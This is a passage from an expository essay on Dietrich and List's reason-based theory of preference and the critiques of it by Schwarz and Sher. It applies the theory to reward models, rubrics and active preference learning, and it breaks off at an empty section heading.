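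A holiday version of an example from the appendix to Dietrich and List shows why the condition matters. Someone is choosing between a rail trip to the Alps, a flight to a Greek island and a drive to the hills near home. The properties that can be salient are being abroad, being by the sea and being reachable by train. The Alps are abroad and reachable by train, the island is abroad and by the sea, and the hills have none of these properties.

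When being abroad and being by the sea are salient, this person prefers the Alps to the hills. If we keep only the salient properties, this is a preference for {abroad} over $\varnothing$. When being abroad and being reachable by train are salient, they prefer the hills to the island, which is a preference for $\varnothing$ over {abroad}. No weighing relation can rank {abroad} both above and below $\varnothing$.

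If the person could also be in a state where only being abroad is salient, the axioms would rule this pattern out. By Axiom 2, both preferences would also hold in that state, because neither the Alps nor the hills are by the sea, and neither the hills nor the island is reachable by train. Transitivity would then require the person to prefer the Alps to the island, but by Axiom 1 they would be indifferent between the two, since both are abroad. Without that extra state, nothing connects the two preferences, and the axioms allow both. The general proof uses the same method, comparing any two states through the state that contains only what they share.

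This condition is weak enough to allow crowding out. If thinking about payment always stops the donor from thinking about helping, and vice versa, then {payment} and {helping} are both possible states but {payment, helping} isn't. The two possible states share no properties, so the condition requires only that the donor can sometimes think about neither.

The theorem determines the weighing relation only for combinations that the person could compare in some motivational state. In the cake example, all four combinations meet this condition because they all come up when sweetness and health are both salient.

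### When the weighing goes round in a circle

In this theory, each of a person's preference orders is transitive, but the weighing relation behind them need not be. Dietrich and List illustrate this with a buyer choosing between three cars, each with two of three properties. A Hummer is fast and big, a Beetle is fast and environmentally friendly, and a hybrid family car is big and environmentally friendly.

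| Salient properties | Preference order | What the lower two cars show about the weighing |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, big | Hummer ≻ Beetle ≻ Hybrid | {fast} > {big} |
| Big, friendly | Hybrid ≻ Hummer ≻ Beetle | {big} > {friendly} |
| Fast, friendly | Beetle ≻ Hybrid ≻ Hummer | {friendly} > {fast} |

None of these three orders is odd, and they satisfy both axioms, but the weighing relation they require is cyclic.

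The circle is possible because no car has just one of the properties. If the market also had a Ferrari that was only fast, an old van that was only big, and a small car that was only environmentally friendly, a buyer considering all three properties would have to put these cars in order, and the circle would disappear. Dietrich and List prove more generally that a complete and transitive weighing relation exists whenever the two axioms hold, provided that two conditions are met. For every combination of properties that can occur together, some alternative must have exactly that combination, and any two motivational states must fit inside some larger possible one. Separating confounded features requires similar variety in the options.

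With that variety, they can also extend the theory to risky choices. The weighing relation then becomes a function $W$ that gives each combination of properties a number, and the value of an alternative in state $M$ is

$$u_M(x) = W\big(\{P \in M : x \text{ has } P\}\big).$$

The person ranks gambles by the expected value of $u_M$. $u_M$ is the theory's closest counterpart to a reward model, but the score it gives an alternative also depends on the motivational state.

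The car buyer's circle can also appear in their choices. If the buyer notices only how two cars differ, they will choose the Beetle over the Hybrid, the Hybrid over the Hummer, and the Hummer over the Beetle. As with the earlier cycle of ornament boxes, no set of scores can represent this cycle, but it follows directly from the buyer's weighing relation and what they notice about each pair of cars.

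### Reasons that depend on each other

Axiom 2 applies only to new properties that neither alternative has. Dietrich and List consider a stronger Axiom 3, which also covers new properties that both alternatives have. Under Axiom 3, adding salient properties that don't distinguish between two alternatives never changes the preference between them.

Suppose a diner is choosing between two fish dinners, one with red wine and one with white. The diner prefers red while thinking only about the wine, but prefers white once the fish becomes salient. Both dinners include fish, so this violates Axiom 3. It doesn't violate Axiom 2, which doesn't apply to properties that the alternatives share. A weighing relation can represent this diner by ranking {red} above $\varnothing$ and {fish} above {red, fish}.

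Axiom 3 rules out such interactions. It requires a stronger condition on the possible states, which is that every part of a possible state is also possible. Someone who can think about sweetness and health together, for example, must also be able to think about either one alone or about neither. Dietrich and List prove that, given this condition, Axioms 1 and 3 hold if and only if a separable weighing relation generates the person's preferences. A weighing relation is separable if adding the same properties to two combinations never changes which one ranks higher. Without the condition, anyone who always thought about every property at once, even the diner, would satisfy Axiom 3 trivially, because nothing could be added to $M$.

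Adding up fixed weights always gives a separable weighing relation. It also fits the usual picture of listing reasons for and against something, where each reason keeps its force whatever else is on the list. Philosophers who accept that picture are called generalists or atomists, and those who reject it are called particularists or holists. Dietrich and List defend only the weaker Axiom 2 in general, because they don't want to rule out cases like the wine and the fish from the start. Their theory therefore departs from the fixed-features view in two ways, since it allows reasons to interact and the set of reasons to change.

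### Bringing in the context

So far, politeness has had no place in the theory, because a medium apple isn't polite or impolite in itself. In their 2016 paper, Dietrich and List therefore attach properties to pairs, each made up of an option and the context in which someone chooses it. The context includes the other options on offer and can also include the surroundings, such as the music in a supermarket, or even whether the person is drunk. This gives three kinds of property:

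- An option property depends only on the option. A yoghurt is low-fat on any shelf.
- A context property depends only on the context, such as whether the shop stocks premium brands.
- A relational property depends on both, such as being the cheapest yoghurt on display.

The motivational state now depends on the context $K$ and is written $M(K)$. The weighing relation is renamed the "fundamental preference relation". In each context, the person sees every option as the set of its salient properties and chooses an option whose set ranks highest.

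If two contexts have the same context properties, the same properties must be salient in both. This restriction prevents the modeller from explaining every change of mind by saying that different things became salient. To claim that a shopper cared about calories on Monday but not on Tuesday, the modeller has to identify a context property that differed between the two days.

A person's motivation can depend on context in two ways. Dietrich and List (2013), in *Reason-Based Rationalization*, call it "context-variant" if different properties are salient in different contexts, as when some shops make a customer think about dieting and others don't. They call it "context-regarding" if the salient properties include context properties or relational properties, so that the person cares about the context itself. In their 2016 paper, they use the term "context-related" instead and give the example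 of a professor who votes for a university reform if the dean and president followed the proper procedures, and against the same reform if they didn't.

### Four people and a basket of fruit

Dietrich and List illustrate these differences with four guests choosing from a basket of fruit, an example based on Sen's polite guest. Each fruit is small, medium or big. Taking a fruit is polite if it isn't the last one of its kind.

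Bonnie cares only about size and always takes one of the biggest fruits. Pauline cares about size and politeness, and she would rather take a small fruit politely than a big one impolitely. Coco usually doesn't care which fruit he gets, but if there is chocolate in the basket, the smell makes him hungry and he wants a big one. William has the same fundamental preferences as Pauline, but the smell of chocolate makes him forget about politeness.

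The basket first contains two apples and a banana. The apples are small but polite to take, while the banana is big but the last of its kind. Then someone adds a small chocolate-covered pear.

| Guest | Salient without chocolate | Salient with chocolate | Takes from the first basket | Takes after the pear is added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonnie | size | size | banana | banana |
| Pauline | size, politeness | size, politeness | an apple | an apple |
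| Coco | nothing | size | any of the three | banana |
| William | size, politeness | size | an apple | banana |

None of the guests takes the pear. It only affects how Coco and William see the other fruit. A model with a fixed score for each fruit can't represent William's choice between an apple and a banana, because that choice depends on a pear he doesn't want.

Pauline's choice stays the same when the pear arrives, but a fixed score for each fruit can't represent her preferences either. If someone removes one of the apples from the first basket, the remaining apple and the banana are both the last of their kind. Taking either would be equally impolite, so she takes the banana because it is bigger. Like William, she has switched from preferring an apple to preferring the banana. She still cares about politeness and size, but taking an apple is no longer the polite choice.

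So William's motivation is both context-variant and context-regarding, while Pauline's is only context-regarding. Coco's is only context-variant, because he only ever cares about size, and Bonnie's is neither. Standard choice theory can represent Bonnie with a ranking of fruits, but it treats the other three as irrational in much the same way. Dietrich and List think this misses an important difference. Pauline consistently follows a sensible social rule, whereas William would probably be embarrassed if someone pointed out how the smell of chocolate had affected him.

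They don't claim that context-variant motivation is always a weakness. For example, it isn't irrational to care about protection from ultraviolet light only on sunny days. The formal distinction shows where a preference reversal came from, but whether the person should be glad of it is a separate judgement.

The four guests also illustrate the risk of limited data. An observer who saw only baskets without chocolate couldn't tell William from Pauline, and one who saw only baskets with chocolate couldn't tell him from Bonnie. A large network that takes the whole basket as its input could fit all four guests, given enough examples of each kind of basket. Without those examples, nothing in particular would lead it to predict that chocolate changes what William does with bananas.

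### Which choices have a reason-based explanation

The 2016 paper also includes a test of whether a person's choices can be explained in this way at all. The modeller first lists the properties that might matter. Relative to that list, Dietrich and List prove that a reason-based explanation exists if and only if the choices meet two conditions:

- If two options in the same context have all the same properties, the person chooses both or neither. Choosing both means that either would do.
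- Suppose that a combination of properties is on offer, and that for each combination on offer, there is some context in which the person chose the former while the latter was available. Then the person chooses it here too.

The second condition adapts Marcel Richter's classic test of whether a single ranking of the options can account for someone's choices. It implies that if two contexts offer exactly the same combinations of properties, the person must choose the same combinations in both.

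Suppose the list contains only the three sizes. The basket with two small apples and a big banana then offers the same two combinations, {small} and {big}, as the basket with one small apple and a big banana. Pauline takes a small fruit from one and a big fruit from the other, so size alone cannot explain her choices. With politeness on the list, the two baskets no longer offer the same combinations, and her choices pass the test.

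Passing the test shows only that some explanation exists, and there may be several. Dietrich and List prove that there is always one in which the same properties are salient in every context, provided that these can include context properties.

### Why not put the reasons into the options?

Someone who thinks rankings are enough could reply that we can define each option as the bundle of properties salient to the person, and then rank those bundles. Dietrich and List give three reasons not to. First, the modeller doesn't know in advance how a person sees the options, and can at best infer it after observing some choices. Second, the same person may see the same option differently in different contexts. Third, a slice of cake is, in an ordinary sense, the same slice whether it is the largest on the plate or the second largest, and we would lose that sense by calling it two different options.

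These replies show that it is useful to separate the options as an observer would describe them from the options as the person sees them, but not that the two approaches differ much once the observer has worked out what the person sees. Dietrich and List accept that the weighing relation can be read as a stable preference over options as perceived. On that reading, "a small apple, taken politely" is very close to the redescribed outcomes that philosophers use to defend a single ranking.

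Unlike labelling each option with its menu, the theory lets a modeller use choices in one case to predict choices in another. Politeness is the same property in every basket, so Pauline's choices among apples and bananas are evidence about what she would do with plums, even if nobody has seen her choose one. This works only if the modeller starts with a sensible list of properties, because a long enough list would fit any choices. An ordinary ranking is the special case in which every property on the list has the form "being this particular fruit", and nobody could use that list to predict what Pauline would do with a plum.

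## The case for fixed features with stable weights

Only two of the four guests at the fruit basket, Coco and William, changed what they cared about. Pauline's choices varied too, but only because the polite choice changed. On the fixed-features view, most people are like Pauline. They care about much the same things in similar proportions from day to day, and behave differently because their options differ. If so, a learner needs a good list of features and a weight for each, but doesn't need a theory of what makes a feature salient.

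### Adding up attributes

Multi-attribute utility theory is the standard version of this view. Dietrich and List count Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's work on it among the earlier theories that bear on reasons without using the word. In its simplest form, an option's utility is a weighted sum:

$$U(x) = w_1 v_1(x) + w_2 v_2(x) + \dots + w_n v_n(x).$$

Here $v_i(x)$ runs from 0 for the worst available level of attribute $i$ to 1 for the best, and $w_i$ is how much the person cares about going from the worst level to the best.

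Suppose a tenant is looking at flats that cost between £1,000 and £1,500 a month, with commutes of between ten minutes and an hour.

| Flat | Low rent (weight 5) | Short commute (weight 3) | Quiet (weight 2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canal Street | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 6.2 |
| Mill Road | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 6.6 |

The model predicts that the tenant will take Mill Road, and it can score any new flat in the same way. The tenant can also check whether the weights make sense. Saving the full £500 is worth 5 points and cutting the commute from an hour to ten minutes is worth 3, so the tenant should be willing to pay up to £300 a month for the shorter commute. If that sounds wrong to the tenant, the weights need changing.

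The main attraction of this approach is that it needs few weights. With ten yes-or-no features, ten weights are enough to rank all 1,024 combinations. A model with so few weights needs less data and is less likely to fit a set of choices by accident.

The drawback of stable weights is that features can't interact, so quiet has to count for as much in a cheap flat as in an expensive one. But this restriction also makes the weights easy to interpret. Dietrich and List point out that we can say without qualification that a reason counts for or against something only when weights add up in this way. If a diner likes red wine on its own but not with fish, we can't say whether "it comes with red wine" counts for or against a meal until we know whether the meal includes fish.

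### A movable list

Schwarz describes Dietrich and List's theory as "a rebranded version of multi-attribute utility theory" that also lets the context select which attributes count. He likes the multi-attribute part but has doubts about letting context select the attributes. He notes that choices that depend on the menu, such as Pauline's, don't require this addition.

Dietrich and List proved that a fixed list of properties can always be made to fit the same choices as a changing one, which also seems to support fixed features. In their example, we can describe Coco as always having four properties in mind: big, medium, small, and "the basket contains chocolate". He is indifferent between sizes when the basket has no chocolate and prefers bigger fruit when it does.

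This lets us keep the fixed list, but not the additive weights. Chocolate is a property of the whole basket, so every fruit gets the same number of points for it, and those points cancel when we compare two fruits. If a big fruit scores 3 and a small one scores 1, the gap between them is 2 with or without chocolate. To make the gap disappear when there is no chocolate, the model has to multiply size by the presence of chocolate. Once it does, we predict almost the same choices for Coco whether we say that chocolate puts size on his list or that it raises the weight on size from zero.

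It may still matter as an account of Coco. The fixed list has to include every property that is ever salient and every contextual feature that might affect salience. Dietrich and List think this can make an explanation less psychologically plausible. In Coco's case, it treats something that affects his appetite as something he cares about. They also describe a trade-off between short lists, which may have to change with context, and stable lists, which may have to be long. So the fixed-features view looks best where a short list works without many interactions, and how often that happens is an empirical question.

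### Red cups and blue cups

Schwarz also doubts that the selected properties are the person's reasons. Suppose someone prefers coffee to peppermint tea because of its taste, and the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones. A model whose only selected property is cup colour predicts the choice correctly, although colour is not why the person wants the coffee.

Defining a selected property as one that is a reason for the person's preference would rule this out, but the theory then couldn't use selected properties to explain what reasons are, because the definition already relies on the notion of a reason. Schwarz adds that it would also be unclear what attention has to do with selection.

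The best reply is in an appendix to Dietrich and List, which defines "revealed" salience by whether a property makes a difference to choices. A person offered two identical blue cups of tea is willing to choose either. If we replace one tea with coffee and they no longer choose the tea, the taste of coffee is revealed as salient. If we instead move one tea to a red cup, they are still willing to choose either. If colour makes no difference in any other such comparison, it isn't revealed as salient. This test doesn't take reasons for granted, and it compares only contexts that have the same context properties, so a change of mood or setting can't explain the difference.

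The reply works where someone can run these comparisons. Dietrich and List intend the definition only for sufficiently varied sets of contexts, and leave the general case open. If the café never serves tea in a red cup, the comparison can't be made. The modeller can also leave cup colour off the list as implausible, just as Dietrich and List would leave out whether a yoghurt label has an even number of letters. That is reasonable, but it relies on the modeller's judgement about what could be a reason, which concedes part of Schwarz's point.

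Even a property that passes the test may not be something the person values. If the cups have lids and the person knows that red ones usually contain coffee, they will reach for red. Colour now affects the choice, but only as evidence of what is inside.

### Rain and umbrellas

Someone is carrying an umbrella because it is raining. The rain is a good reason, but Schwarz argues that it isn't a property they value. If we fully describe the two outcomes, the person with the umbrella is dry and warm but has a slightly uncomfortable arm, and the person without it has free hands but is wet and cold. It is raining in both outcomes, and the first is better because the person is dry.

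Deciding whether to carry an umbrella is a good case for fixed features. If staying dry has a weight of 3 and having free hands has a weight of 1, then in the rain, carrying the umbrella scores 3 and leaving it at home scores 1. On a dry day, carrying it still scores 3, but leaving it scores 4. The preference reverses with the weather, while the features and their weights stay the same.

Schwarz concludes that "reason" can refer either to something that ultimately matters to a person, such as being dry, or to a fact about how an action would bring that about, such as that it is raining. He thinks Dietrich and List model only the first kind, although people often cite the second.

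Dietrich and List could answer that their definition of a motivating reason is broad enough to include facts like the rain. One of their own examples is that someone goes to a café because coffee is available there. They also warn that any formal use of the word "reason" will miss some ordinary uses. Alternatively, they could treat rain as a property of the context, as they do with hot weather. The weighing relation would then rank {rain, umbrella} above {rain}, and the empty set above {umbrella}. This fits the behaviour but doesn't predict that the person will stop carrying the umbrella after buying a waterproof coat, as the weights on dryness and free hands do.

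A better answer uses their extension to uncertain prospects, where people rank actions by expected value. If the chance of rain is $p$, carrying the umbrella is worth 3 and leaving it is worth $1 + 3(1-p) = 4 - 3p$, so the person should carry it when $p$ is above one third. Rain now affects the choice through the person's beliefs. This answer works because it keeps rain off the list of things that matter, so it relies on Schwarz's distinction. A learning system should probably use the same distinction. If it were given the reason "because it's raining" and added rain to the list of things the person likes, it would misinterpret the reason.

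### Reasons as evidence about value

The economist Itai Sher has a theory of the kind of reason that rain is. Sher (2018), in *Comparative Value and the Weight of Reasons*, asks how the weights of different reasons combine, and how weighing reasons relates to maximising expected value. Schwarz, in *Sher on the weight of reasons*, explains the central idea, which is to measure a reason by how much learning it would change the expected advantage of one action over another:

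$$w(R, A \text{ vs } B) = EV(A \text{ vs } B \mid R) - EV(A \text{ vs } B).$$

With the umbrella weights above and a 20% chance of rain, carrying the umbrella has an expected advantage of 3 − 3.4 = −0.4 over leaving it. If rain is certain, the advantage is 3 − 1 = 2. The weight of "it is raining" is therefore 2.4, enough to change the decision.

The comparison with an alternative rules out facts that improve both options about equally. For example, learning that you will win the lottery makes getting a coffee a better prospect, because you will be rich while you drink it. But it isn't a reason to get coffee, because it makes staying in the office better by about the same amount.

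Sher proves that the weights of two reasons add up if neither affects the weight of the other. Otherwise, their combined weight is the weight of the first plus the weight the second has once the first is known. Suppose a forecast alone would raise the chance of rain from 20% to 80%, a dark sky alone would raise it to 60%, and both would raise it to 90%. Their separate weights are 1.8 and 1.2, but their combined weight is 2.1, not 3. These reasons interact even though the weights on staying dry and having free hands are fixed and add up. So finding that people's reasons depend on each other doesn't by itself refute the fixed-features view, because the interaction may lie in the evidence and not in what people value.

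Schwarz has a serious objection to the formula. In the umbrella case, the weight of "it is raining" is $3(1-p)$, which falls to 0.15 when the person is already 95% sure of rain. By this formula, someone watching a downpour through the window would have almost no reason to take an umbrella. Likewise, the wrongness of murder can be a strong reason against it only if "murder is wrong" starts out improbable. Sher accepts this and gives that proposition a "deliberative probability" very close to zero. Schwarz finds this bizarre, and points out that the probabilities then have to be chosen to produce the right verdicts about reasons, so they can't explain those verdicts.

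Schwarz tentatively suggests comparing the case where the reason holds with the case where it doesn't. Adapted to the umbrella example, this gives a weight of 2 − (−1) = 3, however likely rain is. That equals the weight on staying dry, which seems a more sensible result.

### Same food, different label

Framing effects, where a change of wording alone changes a choice, are harder to explain with fixed features. A food that is "80% fat-free" is also "20% fat". If both properties are on a fixed list, the food has both under either label, so it gets the same score.

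Dietrich and List suggest that the label makes one property salient and not the other. Schwarz objects that this requires telling properties apart by description alone, and that an outcome may then not determine which properties it has. Dietrich and List accept the requirement, and use the same food to illustrate why their theory lets different properties belong to exactly the same options. Schwarz's second objection seems answerable in their framework, since the food has both properties under either label and the label affects only which one counts.

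The drawback is that the weighing relation has to rank "80% fat-free" and "20% fat" differently, although nobody could make a food with only one of them. The guarantee of a transitive weighing relation assumes that every combination of properties has an option with exactly those properties, so it doesn't cover this case. A defender of fixed features could instead add "the label mentions being fat-free" to the list. This is more natural for chatbots than for food, because the wording of an answer is part of what people are choosing.

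### Rubrics and named features in reward models

Under the fixed-features view, developers can build a reward model by scoring each answer on named attributes and adding up the scores. A rubric is one way to do this. It lists criteria, each worth a set number of points, and a person or a language model checks the answer against them.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to store cooked rice, and a rubric gives 4 points for correct advice on cooling it, 2 for how long it keeps, 2 for how to reheat it and 1 for a friendly tone. An answer that gets everything right except the cooling could make someone ill, yet it scores 5, while an answer that gets only the cooling right scores 4. A developer could raise the weight on cooling or require every answer to get it right, but that requirement would no longer be a weight in a sum.

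The list of properties in a rubric also doesn't have to be fixed. If developers write a new rubric for each prompt, the context determines which properties count, much as in Dietrich and List's theory. Only a single rubric used for all prompts has both a fixed list and stable weights.

Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, trained ten language models, with between 70 million and about 7 billion parameters, to predict people's choices in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of conversations from Anthropic with 160,800 training pairs and 8,550 test pairs. They then added four named features: the length of the answer, a toxicity score, whether the answer was a refusal, and how similar its meaning was to the prompt's. This raised every model's pairwise accuracy (how often the preferred answer got the higher score) by between 7 and 11 percentage points.

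| Input to the reward model | ROC-AUC | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Text and length | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Text and toxicity | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Text and refusal | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Text and similarity | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Text and all four features | 0.84 | 0.83 |

ROC-AUC measures how well the scores separate preferred from rejected answers overall, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

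These gains are large and slightly surprising, because all four features can be computed from the text, so the text-only models already had the information in principle. Naming the features seems to have helped the models use it. This is some evidence against the hope that a network will find the relevant features by itself, at least for networks of this size, which are small by 2026 standards. The training and test pairs come from the same dataset, so the gains were measured only on familiar kinds of conversation.

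The result is weaker support for stable weights. Oprea and Bâra calculate the score as

$$r = w^\top h + \phi^\top f + \psi^\top (h \odot f),$$

where $h$ is the network's numerical summary of the text and $f$ contains the four features. The middle term gives each feature a fixed weight, but the last term lets its effect depend on the text. This is the same kind of interaction that Coco needed between size and chocolate. The comparison by feature can't show how much of the gain came from each term. Oprea and Bâra do report that the features have weak effects individually and that their interactions influence what the model learns.

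For example, preferred answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of about three words, yet adding length as a feature improved accuracy by 3 points. This may be because people like longer answers to some prompts and shorter answers to others. Length may also be a sign of something else that people wanted.

Individual words don't have stable weights either. In one pair, a user says getting drunk makes them feel better. The preferred answer suggests deep breaths and mindfulness instead, while the rejected one expresses pleasure that the user is enjoying the alcohol. Oprea and Bâra used SHAP, a method that divides a model's score among its inputs, and found that "alcohol" contributed +0.72 to the preferred answer's score and +0.14 to the rejected one's.

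In another pair, a user wants to play a prank on a "nerd" at school. One answer suggests putting dog poop in the victim's locker, and the other suggests finding someone gullible and tricking them into handing over their wallet or phone. Both the annotator and the model preferred the second answer. Oprea and Bâra interpret this as the model penalising openly degrading suggestions more than deception. The annotator may have had the same reason, or may just have found the locker prank disgusting. A toxicity score that responds mainly to crude language would fit this choice well, but it would also favour a politely worded scam.

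## Whether choices alone can reveal the reasons

An annotator who prefers one cruel prank to another could have any of several reasons, and a single choice can't show which. Collecting more rankings can reveal the reason if the possible reasons would lead to different choices in some situation, and if someone can arrange for the annotator to face that situation, but either condition can fail.

### Different reasons, same choices

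Dietrich and List call two models of a person behaviourally equivalent if they lead to the same choices in every context. Their result about fixed lists implies that every reason-based model has a behaviourally equivalent model in which the salient properties never change.

The proof builds the unchanging model from a single list of every property that is ever salient, plus all the context properties. Each option's bundle of properties therefore includes a description of the context. The new model ranks two bundles using only the properties that were salient in the original model in contexts fitting that description. These properties are always uniquely determined, because the theory requires two contexts with the same context properties to make the same properties salient.

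For Coco, the recipe gives the fixed list of sizes and chocolate described earlier, with the ranking

$$\{\text{big}\} \equiv \{\text{medium}\} \equiv \{\text{small}\}, \qquad \{\text{big, choc}\} > \{\text{medium, choc}\} > \{\text{small, choc}\},$$

where "choc" means that the basket contains chocolate and $\equiv$ means "ranked equally". This account and the original one agree about every possible basket, so nobody could find out which is right by watching him choose fruit.

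Choices can still rule out some explanations, such as the claim that polite Pauline cares only about size. Coco's choices show that the context affects him, but not whether it changes what he cares about or is itself one of the things he cares about.

### A test for salience

One way to choose between equivalent models is Dietrich and List's test for revealed salience, which we met with the cups of coffee and tea. The difficulty is deciding which property made the difference to a choice. Someone who takes a large blue T-shirt over a small red one may have wanted the size or the colour. A property is therefore "revealed" as salient in a context if there are two bundles of properties that meet three conditions:

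- One bundle has the property and the other lacks it.
- The person strictly prefers one bundle to the other, in contexts with the same context properties as the one we are asking about.
- The two bundles differ minimally.

The second condition excludes misleading evidence, such as a purchase made on a cloudy day when the question is whether someone cares about ultraviolet protection on a sunny day.

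For the third condition, we describe each shirt by whether it is large and whether it is blue. The bundles {large} and {blue} both lie between {large, blue} and the empty set, $\varnothing$. Two bundles differ minimally if the person has never compared either one with a bundle that lies between them. So if the person has compared the large blue shirt with a large red one, the original pair no longer differs minimally, and we use this new pair instead. A strict preference between the large blue shirt and the large red one reveals that colour is salient.

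This test misses some cases. A shop might stock only large shirts on some days and only small ones on others, so that nobody ever chooses between sizes. Suppose a customer takes the darkest of the large shirts and the lightest of the small ones. Size matters to this customer, since removing "large" from both options reverses the preference between dark and light. Dietrich and List use a more general criterion that looks for such a reversal between two pairs of bundles. The result depends on the modeller's list of properties, though. If the list includes the context property "only large shirts in stock", the two days no longer count as the same kind of context, and the reversal might come from a change in what is salient.

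With enough variety in the fruit, the test recovers the models Dietrich and List started with for all four of their dinner guests. For Coco, it finds that size is salient when there is chocolate and that nothing is salient otherwise. The definition guarantees this result, so it doesn't settle which account of him is right. The test compares bundles only across contexts with the same context properties, so a context property can never distinguish them, and the test can never count it as salient.

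That causes a problem in the case of the professor who votes for a reform only if the dean and president followed the proper procedures. Suppose the list contains only "reform" and the context property "procedures followed". Under the test, "reform" is salient in both situations and the procedures are left out. The professor then has to rank {reform} above $\varnothing$ when the procedures were followed and below it when they weren't, which no single weighing relation can do. Adding a relational property, such as "approves an improper decision", would solve the problem. The test is a sensible convention for choosing between equivalent models, but it doesn't show which one is true.

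### A voter in two elections

Dietrich and List give a case where even the convention fails. A voter supports experienced candidates in a local election and young candidates in a national one. "Experienced" means more than 20 years in politics, and "young" means under 50. Both kinds of candidate stand in both elections, and every candidate has exactly one of the two properties.

A natural explanation is that the voter likes both experience and youth, and that experience is salient in the local election and youth in the national one. But the voter may have supported the experienced candidate locally out of dislike for young politicians, without caring about experience. The test counts both properties as salient in both elections because no candidate lies between {experienced} and {young}. The model it constructs would have to rank {experienced} above {young} to match the local choice and below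 it to match the national one, so it can't reproduce the voter's choices, even though they have a good reason-based explanation.

Watching more elections would help only if they included candidates whose age and experience don't go together, such as a 45-year-old veteran who entered politics at 22 or a 60-year-old newcomer.

| What moves the voter locally | Older veteran or young newcomer? | Young veteran or older newcomer? |
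|---|---|---|
| Likes experience | older veteran | young veteran |
| Dislikes youth | older veteran | older newcomer |
| Both, equally | older veteran | no preference |

The voter would have to face the new pair in an election like the local one. If an unusual candidate made the voter start thinking about something else, the voter's answer would reflect a different context.

### Predicting the next choice

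Choosing between two models can matter even when they agree on everything a person has done, because they may predict different choices in new situations. In the voter's case, the two accounts make different predictions as soon as a young veteran stands for election. Dietrich and List complain that choice theorists often treat the observed choices as the predicted ones too. A model based on the properties of the options can sometimes predict choices involving new options, as when Pauline's choices among apples and bananas are evidence about plums.

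Suppose a shopper chooses a low-fat plain yoghurt over a full-fat cherry one in a supermarket with fitness posters. In a similar shop without posters, the same shopper chooses the cherry yoghurt. Neither shop plays music and neither yoghurt is organic. We model this as posters making "low-fat" salient, while "fruit-flavoured" is salient without them.

Dietrich and List define three ways to extend such a model to new contexts. They differ in how closely a new context has to resemble the observed ones:

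- **The cautious predictor** applies only if the new context offers exactly the same bundles of properties as an observed one. It is accurate if all the person's choices, including the new ones, fit some reason-based model.
- **The semi-courageous predictor** ignores differences in properties that aren't salient. The new context must have the same context properties as an observed one, and its options must look the same as those in some observed context once we remove everything that isn't salient. It is accurate if the fitted model itself can be extended to cover the new choices, which requires that it hasn't left out a salient property.
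- **The courageous predictor** also ignores context properties that have made no difference to what is salient. It is accurate if, in addition, none of the ignored context properties changes the person's motivation in the new contexts.

Here is what they predict in three new situations, all in a shop with fitness posters.

| New situation | Cautious | Semi-courageous | Courageous |
|---|---|---|---|
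| New brands with the same properties | low-fat | low-fat | low-fat |
| Both yoghurts are organic | no prediction | low-fat | low-fat |
| Music is playing | no prediction | no prediction | low-fat |

The bolder predictions may be wrong. The shopper might care more about flavour when the yoghurt is organic, or forget about dieting when music is playing. Dietrich and List say that a large and representative sample of contexts reduces this risk. If none of the observed shops sold luxury goods, for example, the model can't show how luxury goods affect the shopper's motivation.

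The simplest version of the unchanging model treats every property on the list as always salient. It fits the shopper's two observed choices just as well, but it makes no prediction about organic yoghurts or about music, because it treats those options as bundles it has never ranked. Since no property can be ignored, the courageous predictor predicts no more than the cautious one. However, a short fixed list, such as size and politeness for Pauline, generalises well if it is right.

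Dietrich and List also argue that a psychologically realistic model is more likely to hold up in new contexts, since an unrealistic one may fit the old choices by coincidence. They don't test this claim on data, but it is plausible. If chocolate affects Coco through its smell, sealing the chocolate-covered pear in a tin should make him indifferent to size again. If he just wants bigger fruit whenever chocolate is on offer, the tin should make no difference.

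Reward models can't abstain in this way, since they give every answer a score. Developers who rely on those scores for unfamiliar prompts are, in effect, making courageous predictions without listing what they have assumed to be irrelevant. The guarantee that Pukdee and colleagues proved for Bradley-Terry models doesn't cover this use, because it applies only to the kinds of pairs that people compared.

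### Choosing better comparisons

Defenders of rankings have a good practical reply to the voter's case. If a particular comparison would separate two explanations, ask about that one. This is the idea behind active preference learning, in which the program chooses each question according to what it still needs to find out. A common rule is to pick the question with the highest expected information gain,

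$$\text{gain} = H(w) - \mathbb{E}_{\text{answer}}\big[H(w \mid \text{answer})\big],$$

where $w$ stands for the unknown weights and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty.

In the toy-box example, suppose we think the person is equally likely to care only about size or only about redness, which is one bit of uncertainty. We would gain no information by asking again about the large red box and the small blue one, but asking about the large blue box and the small red one would give us 0.47 bits on average, or a full bit if people never answered at random.

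A robot can't always ask the best question in its current surroundings. If every short route to a customer crosses grass, no pair of routes can show whether the customer wants speed or just doesn't mind grass. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by letting the program redesign the surroundings in simulation. The program keeps a range of guesses about the person's weights, picks some that differ widely, and works out what the robot should do if each were true. It then finds the pair of behaviours with the highest information gain. An outer search repeats this in different environments, changing the terrain or the positions of objects, and keeps the environment that gives the most informative pair.

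The first tests of the method used ten simulated users in each of three tasks and measured accuracy by the correlation between the true and learned rewards. The final correlations were 0.998 for landing a spacecraft, 0.979 for carrying coffee over a cluttered table and 0.906 for delivering food. A comparison method that generated questions from its average guess about the weights levelled off at around 0.6. Removing either the redesigned environments or the varied guesses made learning slower or less accurate.

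They then had 25 people answer six comparisons per task with each of three methods.

| Source of the comparisons | Median correlation, tabletop | Median correlation, delivery |
|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Random behaviour in random environments | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Behaviour based on the average guess | 0.51 | 0.38 |

These are strong results for only six answers, although CRED's advantage over random behaviour on the tabletop task wasn't statistically significant. Participants also found CRED's questions easier and less mentally demanding.

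However, Tung and colleagues told participants to prefer keeping the robot away from electronics in one task and off asphalt roads in the other. They also gave the program a short list of features and assumed that the features' weighted effects add up. The study therefore shows that well-chosen comparisons can quickly recover known kinds of preference, but not that they can uncover a reason nobody listed. Suppose a customer avoids asphalt only because of the traffic. If the simulated roads differ in surface but the program has no feature for traffic, it will learn that the customer dislikes asphalt, and the robot will avoid a quiet asphalt path through a park.

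### Moving the laptop instead of the robot

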